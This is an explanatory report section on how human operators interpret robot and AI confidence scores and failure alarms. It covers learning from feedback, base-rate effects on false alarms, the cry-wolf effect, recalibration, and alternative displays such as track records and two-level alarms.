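People can learn to correct a misleading confidence score if they see enough outcomes. In an online experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly picked the more common color among moving dots. There were actually equal numbers of each color, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. Participants learned after every trial whether their judgment was right.

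| Confidence shown | Accuracy in the first ten trials | Accuracy in the last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model this learning as a change in how people translate the displayed confidence $c$ into a perceived chance $v$ that the AI is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

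Here $b$ is a person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly they respond to changes in its confidence. Someone with $w = 1$ and $b = -1$ would treat a displayed 90% as 77% and a displayed 50% as 27%. After each outcome, the model adjusts both values in proportion to how surprising the outcome was.

When scores were consistently too high or too low, people mainly had to change $b$, and most managed it. When scores were reversed, people needed a negative $w$, and 44% of that group never learned to use the scores. Robot scores could resemble the reversed case, for example if the policy produces nearly identical reaches with high confidence at the wrong bay but is split between two good grasps at the right one.

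Feedback probably worked in the dot experiment and not with the city photos because people had more practice. Li and colleagues gave their participants only ten practice photos, and people shown inflated scores in the dot experiment were barely above chance in their first ten trials. The dot task was also unusually easy to learn. Someone who knew the ideal cutoff could have been right 97% of the time.

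Operators could learn that the displayed confidence is too high by seeing the robot fail, but they might never discover that it is too low. If the robot shows low confidence and the operator takes over, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded. Letting the robot finish some low-confidence attempts where a failure would be harmless, such as with a soft toy, would show whether it succeeds.

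### 135 alarms and 40 failures

A failure detector can produce mostly false alarms even when it catches most failures. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and 5% fail. The detector catches 80% of the failures and also flags 10% of the successes:

$$50 \times 0.80 = 40 \text{ real alarms} \qquad 950 \times 0.10 = 95 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only 40 of the 135 alarms (30%) are real. Silence is much more reliable, since 855 of the 865 attempts without an alarm succeed.

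The same detector would look very different on a robot that failed more or less often.

| Failure rate | Alarms in 1,000 attempts | Real alarms | Share that are real | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 8 | 7% | 2 |
| 5% | 135 | 40 | 30% | 10 |
| 20% | 240 | 160 | 67% | 40 |
| 50% | 450 | 400 | 89% | 100 |

Researchers often test failure detectors on tasks where the policy fails about half the time. A detector whose alarms are usually correct in those tests can give mostly false alarms on a robot that rarely fails. Improving the policy therefore makes each alarm less likely to be correct, even if the detector stays the same.

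If 5% of attempts fail and half the alarms are to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 4% of successful attempts. A conformal threshold can guarantee that limit only if it is set using at least 23 successful attempts.

Checking alarms can be worthwhile even when most are false. Checking all 135 alarms finds 40 failures, or one for every 3.4 checks. If each check takes 20 seconds, checking every alarm is worthwhile when catching a failure saves more than about 68 seconds. That is likely when the robot is handling a glass mug but unlikely when it is handling a soft toy. This holds only if operators keep checking carefully after many false alarms, which they may not do.

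### How people respond to false alarms

People may stop acting on alarms after too many false ones, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) explains that robots are prone to this problem because they often behave unusually without failing, so a detector that looks for unusual behavior can overload the operator with alarms and reduce trust.

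*Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) measured trust repeatedly as people worked with an imperfect system. Trust changed with experience and eventually settled. The results suggest that more transparent alarms may reduce the cry-wolf effect. According to MIT News' *Building better trust between humans and machines*, the team was interested in likelihood alarms, which show the system's confidence and the event's urgency instead of only "threat" or "no threat".

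*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) reanalyzed data from 39 people in that study who received ordinary two-way alerts. Each person steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in their images for 100 trials, with a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. For most people, a detector error changed trust more than a correct result did. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four people reported very low trust almost all the time. A display that suits the average operator may therefore do little for someone who never trusted the robot.

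The effect of an error on trust also depends on its consequences. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, had 75 people try to recognize pictures with an automated aid and rate their trust after each of 40 trials. Wrong advice reduced trust more when the person's final answer was also wrong. For a robot, this suggests that a false alarm that only makes the operator glance over may reduce trust less than a missed failure that ends with a broken mug. But at a 5% failure rate there are 95 false alarms for every 10 missed failures, and their effects could add up.

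People may also respond by checking alarms more rather than ignoring them. In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) gave 60 people a similar drone task and two versions of the detector. When 54% of alerts were real, participants reported a threat without checking the images after 18–33% of alerts, depending on what they knew about the detector. When 78% were real, they did so after 48–58%. Some participants found steering boring and preferred to check the images, so the experiment may overstate how willing busy operators are to check.

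Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more failures. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* describes another approach, in which software learns to suppress alarms similar to those an operator has dismissed. This could be risky with a tired operator, because the software would learn to hide the kinds of alarms that the operator had stopped checking.

### Recalibrating and withholding scores

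Engineers can recalibrate a score using outcomes from the place where the robot works. Li and colleagues' results support doing this, because accurate scores produced the largest gains in accuracy. In a study by Nizri and colleagues that seems to conflict with this, 325 people saw a neural network's forecasts of rain or loan repayment. About a fifth of them saw the raw probabilities, and another fifth saw recalibrated ones. Recalibration reduced the average error in the probabilities from 8.9 to 0.8 points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but it hardly changed people's trust or how closely their decisions followed the forecasts.

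However, Nizri and colleagues measured how strongly decisions correlated with forecasts, not how good the decisions were. Inflated probabilities can correlate with decisions as strongly as accurate ones, so the result is weak evidence against recalibration.

They also tried adjusting the calibrated numbers for how people perceive probabilities. If people treat a stated 90% as 80%, for example, the software displays 90% when the true chance is 80%. This made decisions follow the forecasts more closely. On a robot interface, it would bring back the original problem, because the displayed number would no longer match the logged success rate. An experienced operator might also correct for the difference a second time.

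Recalibration works only in conditions that resemble the data used for it, so an interface could withhold the score in other conditions, though none of these experiments tested this. Li and colleagues mention hiding the AI's confidence as an option but point out that people would lose the benefits of seeing it. The interface would also need to recognize unfamiliar conditions. Keller and colleagues found that some easily detected changes barely affected a policy's success, so a strict rule would often hide a useful score. When the interface withholds a score, it should show the reason in its place, such as "no score: not tested in this light".

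### Showing the evidence or the record

The interface can also show the raw camera image or map beside the score so that operators can check it, but this is not enough by itself. Li and colleagues' participants could see the photo but often couldn't tell which city it showed, and inflated confidence still led them to accept wrong advice. A bay number in a robot's camera image is much easier to judge, though an image would reveal less about a weak grip.

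Checking the evidence also takes time from other work. In Du and colleagues' experiment, people could view the drone images or the steering display, but not both at once. Looking at the images let them find threats the detector had missed, but they steered worse when they checked too often.

Another option is to show how often the robot or its detector has been right in the past. According to Nizri and colleagues, a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin found that a model's stated and observed accuracy affected people's trust more than its confidence in each prediction did. The choice of statistic matters. Du and colleagues compared three ways of describing the same detector, and the table shows the results for its less reliable version. Participants could earn up to 15 points per trial for steering and finding threats.

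| What people knew | Values shown | Trusted a silent detector without checking | Points per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the detector is right overall | 74% | 47% | 10.6 |
| How often an alert is real, and how often silence means no threat | 54% and 92% | 84% | 11.0 |
| Share of threats it catches, and share of safe scenes it leaves unflagged | 87% and 69% | 38% | 9.9 |

People who knew the share of threats caught did worst overall. To use it, they would have had to combine it with how common threats were, which is hard to do mentally. An operator who reads that a failure detector "catches 80% of failures" could similarly assume that an alarm is 80% likely to be real, when only 30% of alarms in the 1,000 attempts are. "40 of the last 135 alarms were real" is easier to use.

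Every participant received one of these statistics, so the experiment does not show how much any statistic improves on having none. A record can also go out of date after a software update or a change of lighting. It describes the average attempt, so the operator cannot tell from it that the current attempt is unusual. A record would suit a robot whose confidence barely distinguishes successes from failures, as Zollo and Zemel found for confidence measured before the first movement.

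### Is no number better than a poor one?

Operators might do better with no confidence score than with an unreliable one, because without a score they would at least look at the camera and the map before deciding. Yang, Schemanske and Searle cite a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automated aids tend to improve performance when they are right more than 70% of the time and can make it worse below that. Many robot confidence scores might fall below that threshold in unfamiliar conditions.

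Li and colleagues' experiments can't show whether a wrong confidence score is worse than none, because every participant saw a score. Accuracy rose by at least 6.5 points even when the scores were miscalibrated, but the AI's suggestions alone could have produced that gain. The experiments needed a comparison group that saw the suggestions without scores.

If a score is badly calibrated but still ranks attempts by risk, designers could also use the ranking to show just two levels of alarm. Suppose a higher threshold for urgent alarms catches 25 of the 50 failures and flags 10 of the 950 successes. The operator would get 35 urgent alarms, 71% of them real, and 100 milder ones, 15% of them real. A busy operator could respond to the urgent alarms immediately and check the others when there is time.

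In Du and colleagues' review of earlier research, people generally trusted and acted on alerts more when they stated a higher likelihood. But the review also includes a 2017 sonar study by Fletcher and colleagues in which marking the likelihood of a target did not make people better at finding targets.

Even a very vague signal can improve people's opinion of a robot. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that was made to freeze, misplace a piece or fail to grasp one. After some failures, the robot said that something might have gone wrong, apologized and asked the person to fix any problem. People rated it as more trustworthy and intelligent than a robot that carried on without comment, especially after misplaced pieces and failed grasps. However, the apology may have contributed to the ratings, and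 the robot never gave a false alarm. The study also measured people's opinions, not whether they found faults faster.

Displaying a score in fewer levels doesn't help if the score fails to separate good attempts from bad ones. For example, a position ellipse might be almost as likely to be small at the wrong bay as at the right one. The interface should leave such a score out.
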